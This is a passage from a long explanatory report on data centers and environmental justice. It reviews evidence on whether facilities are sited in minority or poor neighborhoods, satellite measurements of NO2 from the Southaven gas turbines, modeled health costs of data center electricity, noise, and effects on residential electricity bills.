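- White tracts: 200 × 6% + 800 × 2% = 28 hosts.

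The odds ratio is about 1.45, but it falls to 1 if a researcher compares only tracts equally close to a line. The meaning of this drop depends on how the lines came to be where they are.

If utilities ran the lines through redlined Black districts because residents couldn't stop them, the lines are a mediator, and the result of 1 after adjusting for them wrongly suggests that race played no part. The adjustment is right if earlier industry drew both the lines and Black workers to the same districts, because that industry is then a confounder.

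Both histories lead to the same numbers, so no statistical test on a present-day map can distinguish them. Records of when utilities built the lines and when Black residents arrived could help. Both histories may also be partly true, since segregation could have kept Black workers beside the factories after white workers moved away.

In a companion review to their 2015 study, Mohai and Saha use the term "side-effect" discrimination for discrimination by one institution that produces unequal results in another that did not intend to discriminate. Their example is zoning, which officials used in the early and middle twentieth century to separate the races and to put industry in communities of color.

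In a well-known hazardous waste study, Oakes, Anderton and Anderson (1996) compared tracts hosting waste facilities with other tracts that had similarly high industrial employment and found no evidence that companies systematically chose minority or poor communities. That comparison is a fair test of whether waste companies treated minority communities worse than other industrial places, but it does not account for any racist zoning that may have put the industry there in the first place.

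The redlining report's odds ratios are adjusted for power lines, so if race affects siting partly through the location of those lines, the ratios understate the total effect of race. Comparing the ratios with and without the adjustment would show roughly how much of the gap the lines account for.

Adjusting for income can widen a racial gap. Older host tracts have higher incomes than other tracts, and Black neighborhoods are poorer on average, so lower incomes may make Black neighborhoods less likely to host. Comparing Black and white neighborhoods with equal incomes removes that effect, so the adjusted ratio may be higher than the disparity people actually experience.

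If a cluster of data centers drives up the price of nearby land, today's price is partly a result of the siting. Adjusting for today's price is then a mistake, like adjusting for a patient's condition after treatment when studying whether the treatment worked. Researchers can avoid this by using prices from before the developer bought the site.

### Which came first

A map of today's data centers and residents can't show which came first. Mohai and Saha distinguish two ways a racial gap can arise. In disparate siting, companies put facilities where minority or poor residents already live. In post-siting demographic change, which legal scholars have long called "coming to the nuisance", the facility comes first, people who can afford to leave do so, housing prices fall, and poorer residents move in.

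Residents are exposed to the same pollution under either explanation, but the remedies differ. If companies choose minority neighborhoods, governments can change how they grant permits. If the housing market changes who lives near a facility after it opens, fair permits won't prevent the gap from returning, and governments would have to address housing discrimination or the pollution itself.

At least five studies of hazardous waste or industrial pollution tested both explanations. Mohai and Saha's review covers four of them: Oakes, Anderton and Anderson (1996), Been and Gupta (1997), Shaikh and Loomis (1999), and Pastor, Sadd and Hipp (2001). The fifth is Mohai and Saha's own national study.

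| Study | Area and method | Did facilities go to minority neighborhoods? | Did facilities change the neighborhoods afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakes, Anderton and Anderson | United States, host tracts and other industrial tracts | No evidence | No evidence |
| Been and Gupta | United States, host tracts | No evidence for Black residents; some for Hispanic residents in 1970 | Little evidence |
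| Shaikh and Loomis | Denver, zip code areas | Yes, but the racial gap generally lost significance after adjustment for income and similar factors | Little evidence |
| Pastor, Sadd and Hipp | Los Angeles area, a quarter of a mile and one mile | Yes, and race predicted siting better than income and similar factors | No evidence |
| Mohai and Saha | United States, three kilometers | Yes | The racial gap widened, but the change had begun before the facilities opened |

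Been and Gupta also found that facilities were less likely to go to tracts with high poverty rates. The income evidence on data centers likewise gives little support to the idea that developers seek out the poor. Pastor, Sadd and Hipp found that facilities tended to go to places where one minority group was replacing another, even if the overall minority share stayed the same. They called this turnover "ethnic churning" and argued that it matters because new neighbors may not yet have the ties they need to organize.

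Mohai and Saha's national results are similar. Around many sites, the number of white residents was falling and the number of Hispanic and Asian residents was rising a decade or two before the waste facility arrived. They conclude that changing neighborhoods attract facilities, and that the path of least resistance and racial discrimination best explain why. The timing is good evidence that the facilities did not cause the change. It is weaker evidence for the path of least resistance, because a factory closure could have driven white families away and left cheap industrial land for a waste company to buy.

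Births may also explain some of the apparent movement. Mohai and Saha note that in 2000, births minus deaths added about 15 more people per 1,000 to the Hispanic population than to the non-Hispanic white population. If that difference held for ten years, a Hispanic population would end up about 16 percent larger than a white one that started at the same size, even if nobody moved.

Their overall conclusion is that race predicts siting, but their results vary by group and period. After they adjusted for property values, education and occupation, a higher Black share predicted a new facility in only two of the six periods, both between 1976 and 1985. In the two earliest periods, tracts with a higher Black share were less likely to get one. The Hispanic share predicted siting more consistently, in four of the six periods.

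Evidence from Michigan better supports the path-of-least-resistance explanation. Saha and Mohai (2005) found little sign of a racial or income gap in the siting of hazardous waste facilities there before the 1970s. The gap grew in the 1980s and persisted in the 1990s. They attribute this to growing public fear of toxic waste, which led affluent white communities to fight new facilities and companies to look elsewhere. If land prices or old infrastructure fully explained the gap, it should have existed before communities began to object.

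By the same reasoning, if developers choose places where they expect the least opposition, the rapid growth of local opposition should be pushing new data centers toward communities with less power to object. Planned sites are instead shifting toward slightly whiter places. This counts against the prediction that new sites will shift toward minority communities. It counts less against the prediction that they will shift toward politically weak ones, because rural governments are often weak, and the sites that get built despite local opposition may turn out to be in less white places than the full list of planned sites.

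Studies of neighborhood totals can miss people who move near a polluting site after it is built. A tract's census totals are the same whether 300 white residents leave and 300 other white residents arrive or nobody moves. Depro, Timmins and O'Neil (2015) argued in *White Flight and Coming to the Nuisance* that aggregate population changes therefore can't reveal how individual households respond to pollution, so they modeled household moves in Los Angeles County. Finding no change in tract totals after a site is built is weak evidence that households did not move in response to it.

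Pais and colleagues (2014) avoided the problem by following individual Black and white households across the United States from 1991 to 2007, according to Mohai and Saha's review. Among households that moved often, white households tended to go to tracts with less and less industrial air pollution, while Black households tended to go to more polluted ones, even when their incomes and other circumstances were similar. The study shows that housing markets can create a racial gap in exposure even if companies choose every site fairly, though it didn't cover specific facilities.

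The evidence from individual places is mixed. In Gary, Indiana, people of all races and classes were exposed to particle pollution fairly equally in 1950, but by 1980 Black and low-income residents were exposed to more of it because affluent white residents had moved away. *Superfund taint and neighborhood change*, a study of seven contaminated sites from 1970 to 2000, reports little evidence that particular groups moved toward them. One possible reason is that people disagreed about the danger and changed their minds during the cleanups.

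Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues matched every site to the 2020 census. This is a serious problem for the older sites, because the census counted residents after those data centers had opened. It is a much smaller problem for the planned sites. The people counted in 2020 were there before any data center that will open in 2028, and probably before officials approved it, although nobody knows how many of the planned sites will open. A simple improvement for the older sites would be to use the 2000 census for those that opened before 2010 and the 2010 census for those that opened in the following decade.

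### Augusta, Georgia

A study's findings can depend on when it measures the population near a data center. In Augusta, officials authorized a data center in 2022, and mostly Black buyers have since moved into Hayne's Station, a new housing development nearby, according to ABC News.

A researcher using the 2020 census will describe the area before the approval, while one using the 2030 census will include the newcomers. Both will have counted correctly, but only the earlier census can help show whether the area's makeup influenced officials or the developer. Even then, the researcher would have to look at all the surrounding neighborhoods, because the mix of recent buyers in one development is weak evidence of who lived nearby in 2022.

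The buyers don't fit the usual account of coming to the nuisance either, in which people knowingly accept a nuisance in return for a cheaper house. Mabery told Capital B, in a story ABC News carried, that she and her family would never have bought their house if they had known about the data center. If other buyers were equally unaware, the plan for the data center can't have lowered the price they were willing to pay, and they may have paid the full price of a house without one nearby.

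This is a third way for a racial gap to arise. Officials approve a site without telling the public, a builder sells houses near it, and the buyers happen to be mostly Black. The gap can arise even if race played no part in the choice of site and no white residents moved away. The remedy would also be different, since a rule requiring sellers to disclose approved projects would have given Mabery the chance to buy elsewhere. One development can't show how common this is, but it would be most likely in fast-growing suburbs, because many residents there arrive in the years between a project's approval and its construction.

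### How to find the cause

A study that could settle why data centers go where they do would start with the people who lived around each site before its approval. Starting at the opening date would be too late, because several years can pass between approval and opening, and residents may move in or out as news of the project spreads. Mohai and Saha recommend going back at least one to two decades before siting to tell whether a neighborhood was already changing. Researchers would also need to repeat the analysis for areas of several sizes around each site to see whether the result depends on distance.

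The most important missing evidence is the list of sites that developers considered and rejected. A comparison with every other tract in the country includes national parks, apartment districts and many other places where nobody could build a data center. Rejected sites are much better comparisons because developers had already judged that they might have enough land and power.

Suppose researchers obtained the records of 200 site searches, each with five finalists, and the neighborhoods around the finalists averaged 20 percent Black. If neither race nor anything tied to it affected the final choice, the neighborhoods around the chosen sites should also average about 20 percent. An average of 28 percent would mean that something in the final choice favored sites in Black neighborhoods, and internal estimates of price, delay and likely opposition could show what it was. Even if the chosen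 sites were no different from the finalists, developers could have ruled out wealthy white suburbs before drawing up the shortlist. The researchers would therefore also need a wider set of candidates, based on maps of land, power lines and fiber-optic cables.

The study would have to record each site's megawatts from permits or utility filings instead of state averages, and report results by building and by megawatt. It should compare urban sites with urban candidates and rural sites with rural ones. It should also give results with and without adjustment for power lines and zoning. Including the dates when the lines and industrial zones appeared would let readers see how much of any gap came from decisions others made decades earlier.

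Parts of this study are already possible. The database behind Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues' paper draws on permit documents and utility filings, and some of the projects in those records will have failed or moved. Developers hold most of the remaining information. A state that exempts data centers from sales tax could require applicants to name the other sites they considered, and delay publishing the names to protect land deals.

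## Who breathes the pollution

People who live far from a data center may breathe most of its pollution, since wind carries exhaust across county and state lines and much of the pollution comes from distant power plants. Researchers can find out who breathes it by measuring the pollution or modeling where it goes. The best measurements so far concern the Colossus 2 gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi. The best-known national estimate comes from a model, and its authors have since changed how they describe the results.

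### Measuring the turbines from space

The first turbines reached Southaven in August 2025. The fleet's capacity grew to about 1.5 gigawatts by May 2026, comparable to the largest nuclear generating unit in the United States, and to about 1.8 gigawatts by July. The two nearest government NO2 monitors in recent use are 25 and 28 kilometers away, and the nearer one reported no data for the first five months of 2026. Qiang and colleagues instead used two satellites, TEMPO, which stays above North America and scans it every hour of daylight, and TROPOMI, which passes over once a day. Both estimate the number of NO2 molecules in the column of air above each patch of ground.

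A city's NO2 changes with the season, the weather and the traffic, so the researchers had to separate the turbines' contribution from everything else:

- They paired each TEMPO scan taken between noon and 4 p.m. in 2026 with scans from the same date and hour in 2024 and 2025. This removes the effect of the season.
- In each scan, they took the average NO2 level within 5 kilometers of the turbines and subtracted the level 10 to 20 kilometers away, giving more weight to places with similar land use and traffic. This removes changes that affected the whole region.
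- They compared the difference in 2026 with the average difference in the two earlier years.

From April to July, the difference in NO2 grew by 1.10 (95 percent confidence interval 0.58 to 1.66), in units of 10<sup>15</sup> molecules per square centimeter. NO2 near the site had averaged 2.24 in the two earlier years, so this was a rise of about 49 percent. In August and September, the increase was 2.69. TROPOMI, which has a different orbit and calculation method, also showed a clear increase.

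The turbines almost certainly caused the increase in NO2. The increase grew as turbines were added, extended downwind, and was strongest when the wind was too weak to disperse the exhaust. Among 656 urban places across the country, no other had such an unusual change in any year since 2020. Two older power plants nearby would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to produce the increase. Construction doesn't explain it either, because NO2 did not rise in mid-2025, when builders were at work but the turbines had not arrived.

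The satellites measure the total NO2 in a column of air, not the concentration at street level, so without a monitor in the area, nobody can say whether the air in south Memphis exceeded the federal limit for NO2. The satellite figures probably understate the increase, because the calculation uses a typical vertical distribution of NO2 and does not account for a new source close to the ground.

The satellite evidence is much weaker for Colossus 1, the company's first data center in Memphis. In the autumn of 2024, NO2 near the site was 0.25 higher than a year earlier, with a confidence interval that starts at zero, and a neighboring power plant may have caused part of the increase. *We Are the Last of the Forgotten* (Chow, 2025) reported data linking the site to pollution surges in a historically Black area. Both findings can be right, because a small or intermittent source can pollute the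 air nearby without standing out in a seasonal satellite average. The strongest measurements of data center pollution in Memphis are of exhaust from Mississippi.

### The people in the hotspot

Qiang and colleagues defined the hotspot as the area where NO2 rose by at least 0.5 between April and September and counted the people living there.

| Area | Residents | Non-Hispanic Black | Below the poverty line |
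|---|---|---|---|
| Hotspot, Tennessee side | 76,005 | 93% | 31% |
| Hotspot, Mississippi side | 40,111 | 45% | 19% |
| Whole hotspot | 116,116 | 76% | 27% |
| Shelby County, Tennessee | | 52% | 18% |
| DeSoto County, Mississippi | | 33% | 10% |

On each side of the state line, hotspot residents are more likely to be Black and more likely to be poor than other people in their county. If hotspot residents were typical of their counties, about 45 percent would be Black and about 15 percent would be poor. About 30,000 hotspot residents are children.

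The hotspot's racial makeup and poverty rate hardly depend on where the researchers drew its boundary. Halving the threshold gives a hotspot with 156,000 residents, and doubling it gives one with 81,000. The Black share stays between 74 and 77 percent, and the poverty rate at about 27 percent.

Reuters' *Pollution from Musk's unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026) had reached the same conclusion in July. It also reported that the company had installed 59 turbines without federal clean air permits. Mississippi regulators had authorized the turbines as temporary mobile equipment, which they exempt from the usual permits. The dispute is now in court.

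Qiang and colleagues also compared almost 600 census block groups, which are subdivisions of tracts, to see whether NO2 had risen more in Black or poor ones. They ran each comparison with and without adjusting for distance and direction from the turbines.

| Difference between block groups | Difference in the NO2 increase | After adjusting for distance and direction |
|---|---|---|
| Black share 10 points higher | +0.035 (0.013 to 0.049) | −0.010 (−0.018 to 0.001) |
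| Poverty rate 10 points higher | +0.060 (0.018 to 0.074) | +0.005 (−0.006 to 0.013) |
| Median income $10,000 higher | −0.026 (−0.036 to −0.009) | +0.002 (−0.004 to 0.007) |

Before the adjustment, the increase was about 0.28 larger, on average, in a block group that was 90 percent Black than in one that was 10 percent Black. That difference is about an eighth of the earlier NO2 level near the site. After the adjustment, all three intervals include zero.

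Black and poor residents are exposed to more of the pollution because they more often live close to the turbines or on the side where NO2 rose most. The last column adjusts for location, which removes this inequality by design, because two block groups at the same distance and in the same direction should get about the same amount of exhaust, whoever lives there. The column therefore doesn't show that the pollution fell equally on everyone.

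The adjusted figures show that any explanation has to account for why these people and these turbines ended up near each other. A power plant already stood 1.5 kilometers away, which fits the argument that new industry follows old industry, but satellite data can't show why the company picked the site.

### About four deaths a year, mostly elsewhere

The turbines' nitrogen oxides also harm people much farther away, because some of them turn into fine particles of nitrate. To estimate the deaths this causes, Qiang and colleagues first worked out the fleet's emissions from its operating records, at about 216 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour. They then used an air quality model called InMAP to follow the pollution and estimated that it causes 4.36 premature deaths a year:

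- **Tennessee:** 35.2 percent, or 1.5 deaths a year.
- **Mississippi:** 18.2 percent, or 0.8 deaths a year.
- **Everywhere else:** 46.6 percent, or 2.0 deaths a year.

Who is harmed therefore depends on whether the pollutant is NO2 or nitrate. The people whose air changed most are mainly Black residents of south Memphis and Southaven, but the wind spreads the nitrate over a huge area where many more people live.

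Suppose, to use invented numbers, that pollution raises the annual risk of death by 4 in a million for each of 100,000 neighbors and by 0.1 in a million for each of 36 million people farther away. It would then cause 0.4 deaths a year among the neighbors and 3.6 among the others. Ninety percent of the deaths would happen far away, even though each neighbor's added risk is 40 times as high. Risk per person is the relevant measure for judging whether the neighbors get a fair deal, but a regulator deciding whether a pollution control is worth its price needs the total number of deaths.

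The estimate also leaves out some of the most local harms, including particles emitted directly in the exhaust and illnesses that researchers link to NO2 itself, such as childhood asthma. Adding these would probably raise the neighbors' share. The state totals also don't show the race of the people who die, because Tennessee's 1.5 deaths combine Memphis with the rest of the state.

The estimated total ranges from 1.5 to 8.5 deaths a year, depending on the model and on how deadly the particles are assumed to be. The finding that most of the deaths occur outside Mississippi is more certain, since the share is 82 percent in InMAP and about 97 percent in a second model, AP4.

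Connecting Colossus 2 to the grid instead might not have saved lives. Per megawatt-hour, the fleet's nitrogen oxides do about 3.6 times as much damage to health as the regional grid's. But when Qiang and colleagues also counted sulfur dioxide and directly emitted particles, the fleet and the grid did about equal damage, because some of the grid's electricity comes from coal. Grid power would have spared south Memphis and shifted much of the harm to people downwind of coal plants.

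### What the 200-fold gap measures

Most data centers run on grid power. In *The Unpaid Toll*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2024) estimated how that power use affects health across the country. They assigned data centers a share of the pollution from each region's power plants, in proportion to the electricity the data centers used. They then ran the emissions through COBRA, an Environmental Protection Agency screening tool that models where pollution goes and how much illness and death it causes, and converted the illness and deaths into dollars. These "health costs" allow a comparison between places, though they are not bills that anyone receives.

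The estimates for 2023 are about 360 deaths and a cost of $5.6 billion, or about $40 per household. The estimates for 2030, which use a McKinsey projection of electricity demand, are nearly 1,300 deaths and a cost of more than $20 billion.

The researchers wrote in the abstract that the costs "unevenly impact economically-disadvantaged communities", where the burden per household could be 200 times that of less affected communities. The figure of 200 is roughly the ratio between the worst-affected and least-affected counties in the country, which the researchers picked by how much pollution they get, not by their residents' wealth. It doesn't mean that poor communities suffer 200 times as much as rich ones, though the abstract could easily be read that way.

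The ratio of the highest to the lowest county cost per household depends heavily on the lowest. In the 2030 projection, Mason County, West Virginia, has the highest cost, at $986 per household. A ratio of 200 therefore implies a cost of about $5 in the least-affected county. If that county's cost fell to $1, the ratio would rise to nearly 1,000 without anyone breathing dirtier air.

The average in the same projection is $144 per household. Mason County's cost is about seven times that, which is still a large disparity. Han and colleagues use this comparison with the average in the 2026 version of their paper, renamed *Health-Informed Computing*. They keep the 200-fold figure only as a comparison between the highest and lowest counties, drop the phrase about economically disadvantaged communities, and call the national effects "modest". The factor of seven could already be calculated from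 the 2024 tables, so on this point the revision changed the emphasis more than the finding.

The 2024 version did have some evidence about income, since all ten of the worst-affected counties had a median household income below the national figure. But most US counties do, because many of the richest people live in a few populous counties around big cities. If three-quarters of counties are below the national median, ten picked at random would all be below it about 6 percent of the time. The ten are also close together and share the same sources of pollution, so they are weaker evidence than ten independent cases would be. A better test would compare the average cost in poor and rich counties across the country.

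The estimates also depend on how pollution is attributed to data centers. One method assigns them a proportional share of all power plant pollution, including pollution from coal plants that would have run anyway. Another counts only the plants that run harder because of data centers. When Han and colleagues used the second method for 2023, their estimate of the national cost rose from $5.6 billion to $7.6 billion. Switching methods could also change who appears worst affected, since the plants that respond to extra demand need not be the ones that supply most of the power.

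### Rich suburbs and poor coal counties

Data centers keep diesel generators in case the grid fails and run them regularly to test them. These generators emit 200 to 600 times as much nitrogen oxide per unit of electricity as modern or well-controlled gas plants. Virginia has many of them, mostly in Loudoun, Prince William and Fairfax counties. In the 2024 version of their paper, Han and colleagues assumed that Virginia's generators emit 10 percent of what their permits allow, and estimated that this pollution causes 13 to 19 deaths a year and costs $220 million to $300 million.

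The 10 percent figure is a guess, and at the full permitted level the cost would be ten times as high. But a different percentage would change every county's cost in the same proportion, so the guess has little effect on which places are worst affected.

Loudoun County, despite its many data centers, bears only $5.4 million of this cost. Montgomery County, Maryland, across the Potomac River, bears $19.9 million, partly because it has far more residents. The 2026 version finds the highest costs per household in Fairfax City, Falls Church and Montgomery County, all wealthy suburbs of Washington. Fairfax City's median income is 1.7 times the national median. These suburbs are a clear exception to the claim that the pollution falls on the poor. They are a less clear exception to the claim that it falls on minorities, because most of Montgomery County's residents are people of color.

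Pollution from coal plants has nearly the opposite pattern. In the 2024 projection for all US data centers, six of the ten worst-affected counties are in West Virginia, and the other four are nearby in Ohio and Pennsylvania.

| Source of pollution | Highest cost per household | Income there | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup generators in Virginia | Fairfax City, Falls Church and Montgomery County | Well above the national median | Mixed |
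| Power plants supplying US data centers | Mason, Marion and Marshall counties, West Virginia; Meigs County, Ohio | 62 to 80 percent of the national median | Mostly white |

In the coal counties, the claim holds for income but not for race, the reverse of the pattern among neighbors of older data centers. A study that covers only data centers' neighbors will therefore miss the poor white communities that breathe the pollution from generating the centers' electricity. Many of these communities have no large data center and collect no taxes from one.

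The pollution may continue for a long time. Virginia's largest utility plans to keep 2,099 megawatts of coal capacity until 2039 and build nearly 6,000 megawatts of gas plants to meet demand driven by AI data centers.

### Controls that would remove most of it

Much of the burden at Southaven could be avoided with available technology. Selective catalytic reduction adds ammonia to the exhaust and passes it over a catalyst, which turns most of the nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Fourteen of the fleet's mobile turbines already have it. The others produced about 78 percent of the electricity from April to July but 98 percent of the nitrogen oxides. Qiang and colleagues estimate that fitting the controls to all of them would cut the deaths by 88 percent, from about 4.4 a year to 0.5.

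People living nearby would also benefit. Average April-to-September NO2 within 5 kilometers of the turbines rose by about 1.6. If that increase shrank in proportion to the emissions, it would be about 0.2, well below the 0.5 that defines the hotspot.

A cheaper measure needs no new equipment. If the operator always ran the cleanest turbines first, deaths would fall by 20 to 34 percent.

Mississippi requires neither. Its rules treat the turbines as temporary, and they give a regulator who counts only local benefits little reason to demand the controls. Qiang and colleagues worked out the costs and benefits for 29 turbines, assuming that the owner fits the controls when the turbines are new and uses them for 30 years. Future amounts are discounted at 7 percent a year:

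- The controls cost $96.7 million to install and $5.3 million a year to run, or about $162 million in all.
- They prevent $23.8 million of health damage a year across the country, which is worth about $241 million today. The benefits are about 1.5 times the cost.
- Only $4.3 million of that yearly benefit goes to people in Mississippi, which is worth about $44 million today. Counting only those people, the benefits are about a quarter of the cost.
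- Over a single year, even the national benefits come to only about $18 million, against costs of about $102 million.

Ammonia that escapes from the equipment also forms particles. Even if as much escapes as the permit for a permanent plant at the same site allows, the 30-year benefits are 1.2 to 1.5 times the cost.

A state that counts only the benefits to its own residents, and only for the months a turbine spends there, will reject controls that are worth having for the country as a whole. Pollution can end up in a Black neighborhood this way without anyone intending it. The calculation would be the same if the people across the border were rich and white, although they might have had more success in fighting the turbines.

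Whether turbines must have pollution controls depends on the rules that apply to them. In Tennessee, Shelby County's permit for Colossus 1 requires catalytic controls on 15 turbines. Mississippi itself requires them at the permanent plant now under construction in Southaven. The satellites detected no clear increase in NO2 at a data center campus in Abilene, Texas. Seven turbines there had the controls and emitted less than a twentieth as much nitrogen oxide per megawatt-hour as Southaven's uncontrolled turbines. This comparison is only suggestive, because the satellite method could have missed a moderate increase in Abilene.

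The rules at Southaven could leave a dirtier fleet of turbines there for a while. Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* describes fights over the permits, and the state has since set a date by which each turbine must leave. All the turbines with catalytic controls lose their authorization at the end of 2026, while most of the others may stay until dates between March and July 2027. Unless the dates change, the turbines still authorized in January 2027 will emit about 16 percent more nitrogen oxide per unit of electricity than those authorized in December 2026.

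### Moving the computing instead

For data centers on the grid, companies can reduce the harm by changing where and when they compute. Han and colleagues estimated the health cost of training an AI model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 at 13 of Meta's data center locations. For the same amount of electricity, they estimated a cost of $0.23 million in Prineville, Oregon, and $2.51 million in Altoona, Iowa. The difference comes from how dirty the local power plants are, which way the wind blows and how many people live downwind.

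A company with data centers in several regions can send work to the ones where an extra megawatt-hour does the least harm at that moment. In the 2026 version, Han and colleagues found that this would cut the modeled health cost by 22 to 26 percent. Cutting carbon emissions doesn't necessarily reduce the health cost as well. Across 114 US grid regions, the health cost of electricity was only weakly related to its carbon emissions, because soot, unlike carbon dioxide, does more damage near a city.

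Moving computing to reduce its total health damage can increase the harm to each affected household. Suppose, with invented numbers, that some computing causes $30,000 of health damage in a region of 1 million households, or 3 cents per household. Moving it to a rural region with 10,000 households would cause only $20,000 of damage, but that is $2 per household. The total falls by a third, while the cost per affected household becomes about 67 times as high. If the rural households are poor, the move could cut the national health cost but distribute it less fairly. Han and colleagues warned in 2024 that minimizing the total without considering equity could reinforce existing inequities. A company could avoid this by giving extra weight to harm in places that already have a lot of pollution, though the total would then fall somewhat less.

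Catalytic controls and shifting the computing are both strong evidence that this much pollution is avoidable. The controls leave each group's share of the pollution roughly the same, but shifting the computing can make the shares either more equal or less equal.

### Noise

Much less is known about noise. In *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers*, Bray and Dominici (2026) searched for research published up to July 2026 and found no peer-reviewed study of how data center noise affects people's health, and none that had measured the noise from a named US hyperscale data center with calibrated instruments.

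The available readings come from residents, officials, journalists and consultants, and range from 39 to more than 70 decibels. Some people measured at a property line and others beside the equipment, for different lengths of time and with different instruments, so the readings can't be averaged or ranked. In Southaven, the mayor's readings ranged from 39 to 70 decibels. Ngata and colleagues' reading of 28 decibels in Ashburn is lower than any of these, which is another reason not to rely on it.

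The usual decibel scale can also understate the noise that bothers people. Most noise rules use A-weighted decibels, which count low notes for less because human ears are less sensitive to them. A 60-decibel hum at 100 hertz counts as only about 41 decibels. Nearly all the complaints that included details of the sound concerned a steady hum, usually between about 70 and 140 hertz. Low notes also travel farther and pass more easily through walls. A data center can therefore comply with a local noise limit and still keep someone awake.

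The health risk from data center noise is plausible but unproven. Researchers have good evidence that noise from roads, railways and aircraft annoys people and disturbs their sleep, and some evidence that low-frequency noise does too. Bray and Dominici call it a hypothesis that data center noise has the same effects.

No one can yet say whether the noise falls mainly on poor or minority communities. The turbines at Southaven suggest that it might. But one of the best-documented disputes is at Great Oak, a subdivision in Prince William County, Virginia, and another concerns a data center with its own gas turbines in wealthy Loudoun County. Researchers mostly learn about noisy data centers from neighbors' complaints. If people with more time, money and connections are more likely to get their complaints on record, noise in poorer places will be underreported. Poorer residents may also hear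 more of the same noise indoors if their homes have thinner walls and windows.

Engineering changes can reduce data center noise. At Great Oak, Amazon replaced the fans at a cost residents put at about $30 million. The noise fell by about 10 decibels, to a tenth of the sound energy, but some of the hum remained. Bray and Dominici think the choice of cooling system probably matters most, since air-cooled equipment needs large fans and liquid cooling needs fewer, but nobody has tested this by comparing otherwise similar data centers.

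They propose measuring noise continuously at night for at least a week near three to five data centers with different cooling systems, both outdoors and in bedrooms. To learn who lives with the noise, researchers would also have to include data centers that nobody has complained about.

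## Who pays the bills and who gets the money

Utilities usually charge the same residential rates across their whole territory, so households a hundred miles from a data center can help pay for the new substation that serves it. But a data center can also lower those households' bills. In *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices*, Wiser (2025) of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory summed up the evidence as "It could go either way: it's not preordained!"

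### How a data center changes other people's bills

Bills can rise because a large data center may need new power lines, substations and power plants. The utility pays for them and asks state regulators to let it recover the money, plus a profit, through its rates. Regulators then divide the total among households, shops, factories and other groups of customers. Each group argues for a smaller share, and large data centers can afford to hire experts in cost allocation, as an article from the University of Florida points out.

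A data center can also raise other customers' bills through the wholesale market, even if it pays the full price of its own power. In that market, the most expensive plant needed at any moment sets the price that every plant is paid. Suppose households use 1,000 megawatt-hours at $40 per megawatt-hour, and a data center adds demand for another 100, which requires a plant that charges $50. The data center pays $5,000 for its own electricity, but the households' cost rises from $40,000 to $50,000. The extra $10,000 goes to the owners of plants that were already running.

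Bills can fall because much of a utility's cost is fixed. Take a utility that spends $1 billion a year and sells 10 million megawatt-hours, for an average price of $100. A data center then buys another 2 million:

- If serving it costs $120 million a year, the average price falls to $1,120 million ÷ 12 million = $93.
- If serving it costs $320 million a year, the average price rises to $1,320 million ÷ 12 million = $110.

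Other customers gain if the new electricity costs less to supply than the previous average cost. This is more likely where the grid has spare capacity than where the utility must build quickly at today's prices.

### Small and conflicting effects up to 2024

*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) gives the most favorable estimate, that data centers lowered the average residential customer's rates by about 6 percent from 2019 to 2024. Two of the three researchers work at EPRI, a research institute that utilities largely fund. Developers may prefer states where they expect cheap power, which would make data centers look better for prices than they are. To address this, the paper predicts data center growth from the length of highway that a 1947 federal plan gave each state. The prediction is rather weak, although a test designed for weak predictors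 still rejects a price increase. The method also fails if those highways affected electricity prices in some other way, for example by attracting factories.

*Who Pays for Growth?* (Meeks, Pless and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates that a data center opening raises residential rates by 2.1 percent, based on openings from 2010 to 2024 and utilities' prices and investments. For investor-owned utilities, the average increase across all customers was 5.6 percent. Prices rose less where utilities made fuller use of their equipment, as the fixed-cost argument predicts.

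*Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities* (Yue and Zeng, 2026) looks at counties whose utility serves a small enough area to isolate a data center's effect on retail prices. Prices there rose by about 5 percent after a data center opened. Yue and Zeng caution that most utilities cover several counties, so the result may not apply elsewhere.

Kiran Garimella of Rutgers University studied household bills in 24 states from 2014 to 2024 for the New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Are Data Centers Raising Your Electric Bill?* (2026). In his first comparison, bills were $2.09 a month higher in ZIP codes with a data center, a difference of borderline statistical significance. When he compared places that had similar bills beforehand, the difference fell to $0.90 and was no longer significant. Comparing ZIP codes misses any increase that a utility spreads over its whole territory, so he also compared utilities.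 He found an increase of $0.35 or a decrease of $2.00, depending on how he weighted the utilities, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

*Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026), by economists at Chicago and Yale, covers a longer period. It predicts data center growth from each county's distance to old fiber-optic hubs and its share of the urban college-educated population in 1980. By 2020, electricity prices had risen by about 0.9 cents per kilowatt-hour, or some 8 percent of the 2020 price, for every 2.7-fold increase in a county's cumulative data center revenue, if the paper's figure of 0.009 is in dollars. The paper treats such figures as approximate percentage changes, which would make the increase 0.9 percent. But a dollar reading fits better with the average price change it gives, 0.038 over 25 years, because US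 electricity prices rose by roughly half in that time.

When Alvarez and colleagues compare counties only with others in the same state, the effect on electricity prices shrinks to 0.001 and loses significance. Data centers may have grown fastest in states where prices were rising anyway. Or utilities may have spread the costs so widely that other counties in the state paid too, which this comparison would hide. In a revised version that predicts data center growth differently, they again find higher electricity prices, but only after some years.

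| Study | What it compares | Effect on prices or bills |
|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | States, 2015–2024 | Residential rates about 6% lower |
| New Jersey State Policy Lab | ZIP codes and utilities, 2014–2024 | No clear effect |
| Alvarez and colleagues | Counties, 1995–2020 | Higher, but no clear effect within states |
| Meeks and colleagues | Utilities, 2010–2024 | Residential rates 2.1% higher |
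| Yue and Zeng | Counties with a localized utility | About 5% higher |

On a monthly bill of $164, the average in Garimella's data, these estimates range from a saving of about $10 to an increase of about $8. They give little support to claims that data centers had already caused large increases by 2024, but they don't show whether data centers raised or lowered bills.

The consulting firm E3 reviewed 11 studies for the Data Center Coalition, an industry group. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026) found no evidence that other customers had subsidized data centers, and attributed much of the recent increase in rates to inflation, gas prices, wildfire protection and aging equipment. Data centers could still have raised bills without being subsidized, as in the wholesale example above, where households pay $10,000 more although nobody subsidizes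 the data center.

### Higher prices since 2025

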